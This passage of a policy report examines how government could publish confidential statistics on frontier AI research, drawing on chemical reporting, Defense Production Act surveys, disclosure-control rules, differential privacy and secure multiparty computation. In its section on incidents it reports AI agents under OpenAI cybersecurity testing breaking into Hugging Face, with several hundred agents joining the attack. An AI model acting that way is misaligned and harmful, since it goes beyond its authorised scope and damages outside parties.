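The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects data on chemicals every four years through its Chemical Data Reporting programme. A manufacturer or importer generally has to report if it makes or imports at least 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical at one site in a year. In the 2020 round, 5,240 sites reported on 8,649 substances, according to *TSCA 3030 June 2024* (2024) by the law firm Keller and Heckman.

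The EPA publishes more than aggregates. Its *2024 Chemical Data Reporting (CDR) Public Database Data Dictionary* (2026) lists fields for the parent company, the address of each site, the volume of each chemical and how industry uses it, though companies can claim some of these items as confidential. According to the EPA's *Using the CDR Database*, the agency publishes an exact national total for a chemical if no company claims its volume as confidential, and a range otherwise. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* permits exact totals, or ranges where a total would reveal confidential information.

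Suppose two plants make 3 million and 5 million pounds of a chemical. If an agency published the exact total of 8 million, each owner could subtract its own volume and learn the other's. Publishing a range of 1 to 20 million prevents that, but production could double without changing the published range. A range for AI compute could also hide growth, which is what readers most want to see.

A more useful feature to copy is rules that specify in advance what a company may withhold. In the 2020 round, companies could claim their production volumes as confidential without justifying the claim when they filed, but they could not withhold the industrial sector that used a chemical or the function it served there. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, by contrast, the company had the right to cut any non-public information. A law on AI reporting could list the items that are always public, so that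 companies would not negotiate over each release.

The programme is very slow. The latest round covers 2020 to 2023, and companies had until November 22, 2024 to file. The EPA released the data on April 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Updates Public Data on Chemicals Made in, Imported Into US* (2026), almost 28 months after the end of the last year covered and more than five years after the end of the first. EPA's *Access Chemical Data Reporting Data* attributes the previous round's delay to extensive quality checks, competing priorities and a lack of resources.

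Part of the latest delay came from a fault in how the EPA's filing system handled confidential business information. *TSCA 2024 CDR Reporting Deadline Extended* reports that the system sometimes wrongly indicated it had captured a company's confidential information, so the agency extended the deadline by almost eight weeks to let companies check their submissions. A similar fault in a new government system could harm a frontier developer.

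The EPA also uses chemical reports to identify priority chemicals, and Bloomberg Law notes that the agency and the states use the data to decide when a chemical needs rules. A company's report may therefore provide grounds for restricting its own product.

### Industrial-base surveys: confidential answers for policy

The third case is the most legally relevant to AI because it relies on the Defense Production Act, the law that Toner and colleagues suggest using to compel AI companies to disclose information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers US export controls, surveys companies under the Act. Other agencies ask the bureau to study an industry and work with it to choose which companies to survey. According to the Federal Register's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015), a survey may cover research,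 suppliers, customers, finances and even business strategy.

Companies must answer surveys from the Bureau of Industry and Security, and may not send totals where a survey asks for details. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The bureau treats all answers as confidential. For a survey on microelectronics, it promised to publish information only in aggregate form, and for one on the space industry, it added that the answers were exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

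This promise is weaker than CIPSEA's. An official who wilfully breaks it faces at most one year in prison, compared with five under CIPSEA. The under secretary in charge of the bureau can also release answers if they determine that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defense, and governments increasingly treat AI as a defense matter. The bureau's rules restrict publication and disclosure but do not limit the answers to statistical use.

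The surveys are used to inform policy, not for routine supervision as Form PF is. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells companies that their answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding. In January 2024 the bureau asked companies about their use of older types of computer chip made by Chinese manufacturers. According to the *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, the analysis was meant to inform US policy on the chip supply chain. The bureau announced the report in *BIS Publishes Assessment on the Use of Mature-Node Chips* (2024) on December 6, about eleven months after sending out the survey.

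These studies also differ from a regular series. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* counts over 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, on subjects from health care products to rockets. The bureau writes new questions for each, and a term's meaning may change from one survey to the next. The legal power also needs regular renewal. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that in December 2025 Congress extended the act by only eight months, from January 30 to September 30, 2026. Its later overview, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, gives the same expiry date for most of the act's powers. An annual series on AI research would need a firmer legal basis.

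### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

All three bodies collect data from far more companies than the handful that train frontier models. The SEC's statistics for mid-2025 cover 4,002 advisers. Even the smallest category, advisers to large liquidity funds (which resemble money market funds), includes 22. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in 2025 that its surveys would have 28,000 respondents. With so few AI companies, hiding each one's figure takes special rules, and the small number would cause problems even if confidentiality didn't matter.

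One difficulty is that a single company can noticeably change the result. If one of five developers understates its compute share by ten percentage points, the mean falls by two points. The same understatement by one of 4,002 fund advisers would lower an unweighted mean by only 0.0025 points. A frontier developer might therefore have an incentive to misreport, because its return could change the official figures for the industry. Confidentiality doesn't remove this incentive, so a publisher of AI figures would need to check every return against other records, which would be feasible with only five returns.

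The usual treatment of extreme values would also fail. The Office of Financial Research limits the effect of extreme values on some of its hedge fund aggregates and drops filings that appear wrong from others. That is sensible with thousands of funds, but among five AI companies, an extreme value might be an error or come from the one developer whose research had begun to accelerate. Removing it would discard a fifth of the data and possibly the most important finding.

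A data release would also need shared definitions, which AI companies have yet to agree on. Assets and pounds of a chemical have long had settled meanings, but even established programmes have trouble with changes to their reporting rules. The SEC adopted new questions for Form PF in February 2024 and has postponed the compliance date for advisers to October 1, 2026. The EPA has changed the thresholds for chemical reports and warns readers to account for this when comparing years.

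More than two and a half years between writing a question and requiring an answer would be very long for AI. Anthropic's figure for work that Claude leads rose over six months, and a survey held every four years could miss a rise like that. On the SEC's timetable, a figure for the quarter that includes August 2026 would appear in spring 2027 at the earliest.

The industrial-base surveys are more flexible. A general clearance from the White House budget office lets the Bureau of Industry and Security field new surveys faster, according to a supporting document from the bureau. But readers can't follow a trend if the questions change every time. A publisher could keep a few accounting questions fixed, such as spending on compute and staff, and let the questions about what AI agents do change from year to year. When it replaced a definition, it could ask companies to report figures under both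 the old and new definitions for a while, so readers could see how much of a jump came from the new wording.

### The dismissal of the labor statistics commissioner

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the monthly US employment figures, reported that the economy had added just over 70,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimate of jobs added in May and June by 258,000. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, a few hours later. Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* quotes his claim that the numbers were "rigged". There is no evidence of manipulation. CBS News' *Trump nominates government economist to lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* reports that the revisions were large by historical standards, but that the bureau often revises its figures as more survey responses come in.

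McEntarfer was one year into a four-year term (AFP, *Trump names White House advisor Brett as replacement*, 2026), so the fixed term did not protect her. Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. A career official ran the bureau until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on August 7, 2026. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) describes him as an inflation expert who joined the bureau in 2015. Private economists and a former commissioner, Erica Groshen, welcomed the choice.

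The statistics themselves seem to have stayed free of political interference. In the year between the two commissioners, the bureau reported job losses in some months and a jump in inflation. Hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, it published the largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing. Matsumoto promised the Senate that career staff would approve any change in data or methods, and that the bureau would announce the change beforehand and publish the supporting research with the announcement.

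The bureau's capacity suffered more visibly, though not only because of the dismissal. Mutikani reports that more than a third of senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, after years of low funding and the mass departures of federal workers in 2025. The bureau reduced its sample for consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. It could not collect the data for October's unemployment rate during a 43-day government shutdown, so for the first time in its history it did not publish the rate for a month. Groshen fears that a plan to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees will affect the people who produce statistics.

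A new AI statistics office would be easier to damage than the BLS. The BLS had long-serving staff who kept applying its methods without a confirmed head, and outside economists who knew its figures well enough to defend them. A new office would have neither at first, and few outsiders could check its numbers. Its figures could also embarrass a government that had promised to win an AI race or to slow AI down. CIPSEA would not help much, because it protects the companies that respond but not the official who publishes the results.

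## Can figures from a handful of companies hide each company?

Legal penalties discourage officials from leaking a company's answers, but readers may be able to work those answers out from the published figures. If a total covers only two companies, as in the example of the two chemical plants, each can subtract its own figure to find the other's. Statisticians use disclosure control rules to check totals for this kind of risk before publication. These rules were designed for business tables in which most totals cover many companies, whereas a total for frontier AI might cover only five.

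### Testing a total

The simplest rule sets a minimum number of respondents. The usual minimum is three, according to *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide from sdcTools, which maintains disclosure-control software. With three companies, each can work out only the combined amount of the other two.

Requiring a minimum number of companies doesn't help much when one is far bigger than the rest. In one of the guide's examples, a region has one large mining company and 50 very small ones. The large company accounts for 99% of the turnover, so the regional total is a close estimate of its turnover. Under the dominance rule, a total is unsafe if the largest *n* companies account for more than *k*% of it. A rule with *n* = 1 and *k* = 90 would block publication here.

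A dominance rule that considers only the largest company ignores what the second-largest can work out from its own figure. sdcTools gives the example of a total of 100,000 in which the two largest companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The largest contributes only half, so the rule allows the total to be published. But the second-largest can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that the largest contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2% above the true figure.

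The p% rule takes the runner-up into account. A total X is unsafe if

$$X - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{100} \times x_1$$

where x<sub>1</sub> is the largest contribution and x<sub>2</sub> the second largest. The left side is what remains after removing both. It is also the runner-up's error if it subtracts its own contribution from the total and assumes that the rest belongs to the leader. No other company acting alone can estimate a rival more closely than this, relative to the rival's size.

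Suppose five developers, A to E, use 50, 35, 6, 5 and 4 units of compute for research, or 100 in total. Removing A and B leaves 15 units, which is 30% of A's 50. The total passes at p = 20, which requires a remainder of at least 10 units (20% of 50). B can subtract its own 35 units from the total, but this shows only that A uses at most 65.

The same total would fail a dominance rule that caps the combined share of the two largest companies at 80%, since A and B have 85%. In sdcTools, that rule is the counterpart of p = 25, and the total passes at p = 25 too. The publisher's choice of rule could therefore determine whether the public sees the figure. The guide recommends the p% rule because the dominance rule tends to block totals that are reasonably safe.

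Both rules also depend on who shares information. If B and C pooled their data, they could subtract their combined 41 units from the total and work out that A has at most 59. That is only 18% too high, so the total would fail at p = 20. Rivals may be unlikely to cooperate, but the guide notes that a financial adviser working for several companies could do the same calculation. A cloud provider that rented chips to both B and C could do it too.

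According to the guide, agencies must keep the value of p secret. If B knew that p was 20, it could infer from the publication of the total that the remainder was at least 20% of A's compute. B could then lower its upper bound on A's compute from 65 units to 65 ÷ 1.2, or about 54. A publisher could still announce that it uses the p% rule, but readers couldn't check whether it had applied the same threshold each time.

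### Outside estimates

The p% rule assumes that B knows very little about the smaller companies, but in AI, B would probably know a good deal. Chan and colleagues recommend that third parties estimate the distribution of compute from public sources, and consider this one of the most feasible measures for outsiders to start with.

Suppose such estimates put C, D and E at 15 units in total, plus or minus 2. B can then calculate:

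$$A = 100 - 35 - (15 \pm 2) = 50 \pm 2$$

B now knows A's compute to within 4%, although the total passed the p% rule at 20.

An extension called the (p,q) rule allows for this. It assumes that the runner-up can estimate the remainder to within q%, and treats the total as unsafe if

$$X - x_1 - x_2 < \frac{p}{q} \times x_1$$

An error of 2 units on 15 makes q about 13, so the right side is 75. The remainder is only 15, so the total fails.

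B could estimate A's compute to within 20% even with a poor estimate of the combined compute of C, D and E. That estimate needs to be accurate only to within 10 units, so any figure between 5 and 25 would bring B too close to A's true value. Publishing an exact total is therefore hard to justify when one or two developers account for most of it.

A single company's figure is harder to work out from an average or total when the companies' figures are more equal. In the earlier example of capital shares, five developers reported 50, 60, 65, 75 and 90 percent. To use the average to estimate the leader's share to within 20%, the developer at 75% would have to estimate the sum of the other three shares, 175 points, to within 18 points, or about 10%. With the compute total, its estimate for the others could be off by as much as 67%. Capital share is also less sensitive than compute, so average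 capital share is a better candidate for publication than total compute.

A company may also have less to lose from a release if rivals can already estimate its figures. If B already knew from public sources that A used between 47 and 53 units, it would learn little more from the published total. The harm depends on how much the release narrows rivals' estimates. In *Using Uncertainty Intervals to Analyze Confidentiality Rules for Magnitude Data in Tables*, Massell (2006), a statistician at the US Census Bureau, points out that an agency controls only the precision of its own figures and can't make outside information less accurate. Before each release, a publisher of AI figures would need to find out how closely the best-informed rival could already estimate each company's figure.

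### What else gives a company away

Participants can learn more than the public even from a total that passes these rules. The developer with a capital share of 90% can multiply the published mean of 68% by five, subtract its own share, and divide by four to find that its rivals average 62.5%, though it can't tell which rival has which share. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* calls such a participant an "internal attacker". Any exact mean allows this calculation if participants know how many companies reported. This also raises the question of whether competition law allows rivals to learn this much about one another.

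Readers can infer more about each company from an average percentage as it approaches 100%. If five developers average 95%, their shares add up to 475. Four of them can contribute at most 400, so even the lowest share must be at least 75%. If AI research comes to depend almost entirely on compute, readers will therefore be able to estimate each developer's capital share closely from the average.

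Joining or leaving the survey also exposes a company's data. Suppose a sixth developer joins and total compute rises from 100 to 107 units. If readers think the other five changed little, they will conclude that the newcomer uses about 7 units. Growth at the other companies would normally make this estimate less accurate. But a careful publisher would want to report the new period's total both with and without the newcomer, so that readers could follow the trend, and subtracting one total from the other would give the newcomer's exact compute.

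Publishing a breakdown alongside a total can also reveal a withheld figure. sdcTools describes an industry with a total production of 56,600 and three subsectors, where the agency has withheld the figure for one. The other two produced 47,600 and 8,002, so anyone can work out that the withheld figure is 998. The agency has to withhold a second subsector's figure to protect the first. If a publisher of AI data released a worldwide total and a US total, and only one developer outside the United States had reported, readers could find that developer's figure by subtraction.

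Companies can also expose others' data by publishing their own. The guide gives the extreme case of 100 companies, 99 of which are on the stock market and must publish their data, so anyone can work out the remaining company's figure from the total. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish figures on their research under their own names. If such figures used the same definitions as an official total, rivals could subtract them from it. If four of five developers published their capital shares, anyone could calculate the fifth's share from the official mean, even if that company had reported it only on a promise of confidentiality.

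A published maximum is especially revealing for compute, because readers may already know which company has the most. If rivals know it is company A, they can learn A's exact research compute from a published maximum of 50 units.

Publishing several statistics together makes it easier to work out each company's figure. Suppose a publisher reports that the five capital shares have a mean of 68%, a median of 65% and a range of 50% to 90%. The shares add up to 340, and three of them are now public (50, 65 and 90), so the other two must add up to 135. The developer at 60% can subtract its own share and find that the last one is 75%. It then knows all four of its rivals' shares, but not which rival each belongs to. A publisher therefore has to test together all the figures it releases, including those from earlier years.

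### Ranges and rounding

The most direct remedy is to make the total less exact, and sometimes a small change is enough. In an example from Massell, four companies have sales of 92, 50, 5 and 3, and the second-largest knows roughly what the two smallest sell. Publishing a range of 148 to 152 instead of the exact total of 150 stops the second-largest company from estimating the largest company's sales to within 10%.

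The compute figures for the five developers need more blurring, because outside estimates are better and the 20% margin is wider. The table shows what B could work out about A's 50 units if B knew the compute of C, D and E to within 2 units.

| Published total | What B can infer about A | Midpoint | Protects A at p = 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 48 to 52 | 50 | No |
| 100, rounded to the nearest 10 | 43 to 57 | 50 | No |
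| 100, rounded to the nearest 20 | 38 to 62 | 50 | Yes |
| Range of 92 to 108 | 40 to 60 | 50 | Just |
| Range of 90 to 115 | 38 to 67 | 52.5 | Yes |

Symmetrical ranges have a weakness. If B guesses the midpoint, it gets A's compute exactly right in every row but the last. B can't be certain of its guess, but it might still act on it. Massell calls this a midpoint attack and suggests off-centre ranges. Rounding usually makes the range off-centre anyway, because the true total is rarely a round number, but in this example it is.

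Blurring also hides changes, as the ranges for chemicals do. With rounding to the nearest 20, total compute could grow from 90 to almost 110, by more than a fifth, and the published figure would stay at 100. This matters more for measures that change slowly. If research compute doubled every year, readers could still see the growth. But a capital share might rise by only a few points, and a range wide enough to protect each developer could hide the increase completely.

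### Suppression and consent

An agency can withhold an unsafe figure instead of blurring it. sdcTools describes this as the most popular method for business statistics, where an agency can leave one cell of a table blank and publish the rest. A publisher of AI figures might have only one total for each measure, so withholding it would leave nothing to publish for that measure.

Withholding a total could itself reveal information. Suppose A increased its compute from 50 to 80 units while the other developers stayed the same. The remainder of 15 would then be less than 20% of A's compute, and the publisher would have to withhold a total it had released the year before. The public would lose the figure just when it was most interesting, though readers who understood the rule could guess that one developer had pulled far ahead.

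Companies can also sign waivers that, according to sdcTools, allow an agency to publish a total even if it might expose them. The agency then applies the p% rule to the largest company that hasn't signed. If A signed, the publisher would have to protect B. B would be safe under the rule, because from the total alone A could work out only that B uses at most 50 units, which is 43% too high. But with the outside estimates A could place B at 35 plus or minus 2, so the publisher would need B's consent too.

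With both waivers, the total would be fairly safe for everyone else. To estimate C's 6 units to within 20%, A would have to estimate the combined compute of B, D and E, which is 44 units, to within 1.2 units. Consent from two developers could therefore allow an exact total to be published, but relying on it would give each of them a veto. A developer could agree while it looked strong and withdraw when it fell behind, leaving gaps in the series.

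In European foreign trade statistics, an agency protects a company only if the company has asked for protection and accounts for more than a certain percentage of the figure. The usual rules protect companies without a request. According to the guide, those rules would have forced agencies to withhold a very large part of these detailed tables, and for a long time few companies seriously objected to the lighter rule. An AI law could likewise allow publication unless a developer asked for protection. That would probably work better for capital share than for compute, where large developers have a strong reason to ask.

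### Random noise and differential privacy

A publisher can also add a random number to a figure before releasing it. The Office for National Statistics' *Overview of statistical disclosure control* describes two methods the agency used for UK census outputs, rounding with a threshold and making small random changes, and says that both make the data less useful. Small changes matter much less in a census, which counts millions of people, than in an average of five companies.

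Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise is enough. It compares two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in one respondent's answer. A method M for producing the published figure meets the standard if, for every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

In differential privacy, the parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one company's answer can affect the published results. At ε = 1, changing that answer can make any result at most e, or about 2.7, times as likely. This limit holds whatever else a reader knows, including outside estimates and every other company's data, so differential privacy would address the main weakness of the p% rule.

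The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest difference that one respondent could make. If five developers each report a percentage between 0 and 100, a change from 0 to 100 by one developer moves the mean by 20 points. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its scale, b, is the largest possible change divided by ε, and its standard deviation is √2 times the scale:

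$$b = \frac{100/5}{1} = 20 \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{2} \times 20 \approx 28$$

With a standard deviation of 28 points, a true mean of 68% could easily be published as 40% or 96%. The published figure would be off by more than 20 points over a third of the time. For the 4,002 fund advisers in the SEC's statistics, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of only 0.035 points.

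A publisher could reduce the noise by choosing a larger ε, but the privacy guarantee would soon become meaningless. Reducing the standard deviation to 2 points would require an ε of about 14, and one developer's answer could then make a result over a million times as likely. Alternatively, the publisher could assume that every share lies between 40 and 100. This would cut the standard deviation to 17 points, but the publisher would have to record any lower share as 40.

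Repeated releases make the problem worse because readers can average out the noise if the true figure changes slowly. The simplest way to keep the overall ε at 1 across four quarterly figures is to give each an ε of 0.25, which raises the standard deviation of the noise in each figure to 113 points on a 100-point scale. With five companies, differential privacy at this strength would make the figures too noisy to be worth publishing.

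### Totals without a trusted collector

Blurring, withholding and adding noise limit what readers learn from the published figure, but whoever collects the data still sees every company's answer and might leak it. Secure multiparty computation removes this risk by letting companies calculate a total together without showing their own figures to anyone.

*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed such methods for banks after the financial crisis. Regulators and investors had lacked data on risks building up across the industry, but financial companies rely heavily on trade secrets and would have harmed themselves by publishing their positions.

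To compute a sum, each company privately sends a different random number to every other company. It then takes its secret figure, adds the random numbers it received, subtracts the ones it sent, and announces the result. When the companies add up their announced results, the random numbers cancel because each was added once and subtracted once, leaving the sum of the secret figures.

Abbe and colleagues illustrate this with three parties whose secret figures are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each party sends numbers to the other two, then adds the numbers it receives to its secret figure and subtracts the numbers it sent. The party with 0.1 receives 1.1 and 0.3 and sends 1.4 and 2.1, which leaves it with −2. The method counts like a clock that returns to zero at 3, so −2 becomes 1, and the party announces 1. The others do the same and announce 1.1 and 1.5. The three announced numbers add up to 3.6, which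 becomes 0.6 on the clock, the correct total. The announced numbers reveal nothing about the secret figures except their sum.

They also ran the method on real data from Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, and obtained the exact combined total of the three banks' property loans for each quarter between 1986 and 2010. The data were already public, so the test showed that the arithmetic works but not that rival banks would agree to take part.

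The technique protects the inputs to the calculation but doesn't change the published total, so B could still subtract its own 35 units and use outside estimates to find A's compute. More complex statistics can reveal more. Abbe and colleagues suggest computing a Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each company's share of the total, to show how concentrated a market is. For the five developers it would be 0.3802. If B knew both this index and the total, it could place A between 47.7 and 50.1 units without outside estimates.

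The guarantee also assumes that the companies follow the procedure and don't collude, and it doesn't prevent them from submitting false figures. Abbe and colleagues expect secrecy to encourage honesty, since a company gains little by falsifying a figure that stays private. This is less convincing for AI, where a developer that wanted to prevent regulation would still have a reason to understate its automation. Abbe and colleagues would keep random examinations and severe penalties for false reports, but an examiner would need to see a company's records, so the company would have to trust the examiner.

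### The Boston wage-gap study

A long-running study of pay in Boston shows that companies will accept secure multiparty computation. From 2013 the city wanted employers to contribute payroll data to a study of pay gaps by sex and race. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity et al., 2024) reports that local businesses supported the idea but feared legal and commercial trouble if their data got out. Organizations that might have held the data also feared lawsuits. The project stalled until Boston University offered to run it with secure multiparty computation.

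Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, describe how the system divides the information. Each employer enters its pay data into a web page, which hides the numbers with random masks. The university receives the masked numbers, and only the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which leads the study, can decrypt the masks. Neither can read an employer's data alone, but together they can calculate the totals. If they broke their promise and combined their data, they could uncover individual answers. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that both would then risk legal liability and damage to their reputations.

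In 2017 the study covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce. It is still running, and Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) puts the gap at 12 cents in 2025, down by nearly half in two years. According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, employers can also use the technique to comply with the state's pay reporting law, while researchers and officials see only aggregates.

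The study took two years to prepare, and much of that time was spent explaining the method to employers. Organizers must also settle every question before a two-week session begins. Frontier developers would understand the cryptography more easily, but they would probably argue longer over definitions.

The same team ran a smaller calculation that is closer in size to the AI case. In March 2018, nine companies combined four figures on their dealings with local minority-owned businesses. One company hit the system's upper limit for a number, causing an error. The organizers fixed it, but Lapets and colleagues warn that such mistakes are hard and often impossible to correct because nobody can look at the individual entries. With only five developers, one wrong entry could ruin the result.

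Secure computation would also remove one of the main benefits of the arrangement proposed for AI, because a government that received only totals couldn't question an odd answer or act on a dangerous one. The technique fits better with the other possible reading of Chan and colleagues' recommendation, in which someone pools the figures before they reach the government. It might also allow a total covering both American and Chinese developers. Abbe and colleagues hoped that it would help regulators in different countries work together, since neither side would have to hand over its companies' data. But each government would have to trust that the other's companies had entered true figures.

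### Incidents without names

An account of an incident can't be added into a total that conceals which company it came from, and readers may recognize the event from other sources even without the company's name.

In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, Sweeney (2013) used news stories to identify patients in hospital records that the state sold for $50. The records covered almost every hospital stay in the state and listed diagnoses, procedures and charges, but no patient names. Sweeney searched local newspapers from 2011 for stories containing the word "hospitalized", which often named the person and described the accident or assault. Of 81 cases, 35 matched exactly one record. A reporter confirmed matches by contacting the patients. Sweeney adds that employers and financial organizations often know the same kind of detail that newspapers print.

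Frontier developers would be much easier to identify than those patients, since there are only a few and reporters follow them closely. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion within days, and OpenAI and METR published reports in August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. If a government body later described "an evaluation in which several hundred agents attacked another company", anyone who had followed the news would know which developer it meant.

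Recognizing OpenAI would do little harm in this case, because its name was already public. The greater risk is that an official record would contain more than the news did. In Sweeney's work, newspapers gave patients' names and hospital records added their diagnoses. Similarly, readers could identify a developer from press reports, then learn from the official account which safeguard had failed or how long staff had ignored a warning. A company that expected this might leave such details out of its confidential report.

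The publisher could make the account vaguer by dropping the number of agents, the month and the type of target, and saying only that agents under test had gained access to an outside system. That account would be harder to trace, but other developers would learn much less from it about how to prevent a similar attack. Even then, the victim and former employees of the developer might recognize the incident.

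If a publisher gave a company the same label, such as "Developer B", in every record, a reader who recognized one famous incident could attribute all of B's other incidents to that company. But without labels, readers couldn't tell whether five incidents had happened at five developers or all at one.

Counting incidents instead of describing them avoids some of these problems, but small counts can still reveal individual companies' figures. If the publisher reports one severe incident in a year, the developer responsible learns that none of its rivals reported one. A count of zero reveals every developer's figure, though none of them is likely to object. A safer option is to publish a finding based on several incidents, for instance that poorly isolated test environments were a cause in six cases out of ten. Developers could learn what to fix from such a finding without seeing a description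 of any one event, but the publisher could release it only after enough incidents had occurred at several companies.

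## How long should publication be delayed?

Even when a published total hides each company's figure, competitors can learn from it what the industry as a whole is doing now. Delaying publication protects that information until it is less useful to them.

Delaying publication works only if the figure loses value to competitors faster than to the public. Suppose, with invented rates, that its value to competitors halves every three months and its value to the public halves every year. A six-month delay would then remove 75% of its value to competitors but only 29% of its value to the public. If both values halved every six months, the same delay would only make the figure half as useful to everyone.

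How quickly a delay harms the public depends on how people use the figures. Researchers estimating r, the returns to research effort, need a long record, and a year-old entry is almost as useful to them as a new one. People arguing for or against limits on AI research need to know what is happening now. Chan and colleagues warn that, even without a deliberate delay, the window for intervening may have narrowed considerably by the time their measures show a worrying trend. The government could still act at once on the confidential reports, but the people who might press it to act would have old figures.

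Data doesn't always lose its value to rivals quickly either. In the earlier example of five developers, B could use the published total to work out that A had about 50 units of compute. If B learned this a year late, A might have 100 units by then. But if A's compute had doubled every year for some time, B could estimate the current figure by doubling the old one. Delay therefore hides a sudden change of plan better than it hides steady growth.

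### The lag and the interval between releases

The age of the latest available figure also depends on how often the publisher releases one. If a quarterly figure comes out six months after the quarter ends, it describes work that is 6 to 9 months old on release day. By the time the next figure replaces it three months later, that work is 9 to 12 months old.

A publisher can give readers more recent information without shortening the lag by releasing figures more often. With a six-month lag, the latest monthly figure would describe work 7 to 8 months old just before the next release, while the latest yearly figure would describe work 18 to 30 months old. More frequent releases would also give rivals more figures to compare, and let them see more precisely when the industry changed course. Some events, such as launches of large training runs, may be too rare for monthly figures.

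Long gaps between releases can add to the delay. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years, but it releases a full calendar year at a time and has no set release date. As a result, significant portions stay unavailable for six years, according to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*. A law on AI figures could prevent this by setting a maximum age for the data at publication as well as a minimum delay.

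Some delay is unavoidable because companies have to compile their figures and the publisher has to check them. METR's report on four developers, for example, came out about nine weeks after its assessment window closed. A three-month delay would therefore add little to the time the work takes, whereas most of a one-year delay would be deliberate.

### How far AI moves during the lag

If a capability doubles every *d* months, then after a lag of *L* months it will have grown by a factor of

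$$2^{L/d}$$

| Lag | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 4 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 16 times |

The four-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It refers to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. At this pace, readers waiting for the next quarterly release in the example above would have figures from a time when AI systems could handle tasks only a fifth to an eighth as long as those they can handle by then.

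The six-month column is closer to the long-run average. Globaia gives a horizon of 2 seconds for 2019 and roughly 17 hours for April 2026. That is about 15 doublings in seven years, or one every five to six months. The four-month estimate therefore depends on the recent, faster pace being real and continuing.

Both parts of that assumption are open to dispute. METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, so the latest values are also the least certain. The result also depends heavily on the success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR attributed the upper limit of its estimate, over 20 hours, to noise from limited test data. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*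 (2025) makes a more basic objection, that test scores are poor indicators of what AI systems can do in the real world. The table shows how out of date a figure on test performance would be, not how much AI research had changed.

It is also uncertain whether the faster pace will last. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, suggests that the model's unusually large gain may have come from its size. If so, later models could return to a slower pace. METR's later study of Anthropic counts against this explanation. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

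The same study suggests that a fixed lag can hide more progress as development speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If so, a one-year lag now hides about as much progress as a two-year lag did previously, and a publisher that had chosen six months at the old pace would have to cut the lag to about three months to hide the same amount. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's own reservations that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would exaggerate the acceleration.

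### A six-month lag applied to Anthropic's figures

Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Anthropic's data. With a six-month publication delay, readers at the end of August would have seen February's figure and concluded that AI systems led almost none of the work. August's figure would not have appeared until the end of February 2027.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Anyone who checked the official figure that day to see whether his concern was justified would still have found less than 1%.

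A three-month lag would have been better but still misleading. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the share in March as 1%. At the end of August, readers would have seen the figure for May, which would have been 11% if the share rose in a straight line after March, but only about 4% if it grew by the same percentage each month.

This is an extreme case from one company over six months. Other companies' figures might have risen more slowly, so an industry average could have changed less. But the public would most want to know about a sudden rise like this, and a delay hides more of it than of a gradual one.

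In this case the lag would also have protected little, since Anthropic published August's figure voluntarily on September 17.

### Discount-window loans: two years for names

Banks that need cash can borrow from the Federal Reserve through its discount window. A bank may not want its depositors to know that it had to borrow, while taxpayers have an interest in knowing who received the loans. Under a 2010 law, the Federal Reserve names the borrowers after about two years. Its *Quarterly Transaction Data* also gives the dates of each loan, the interest rate and information about the collateral.

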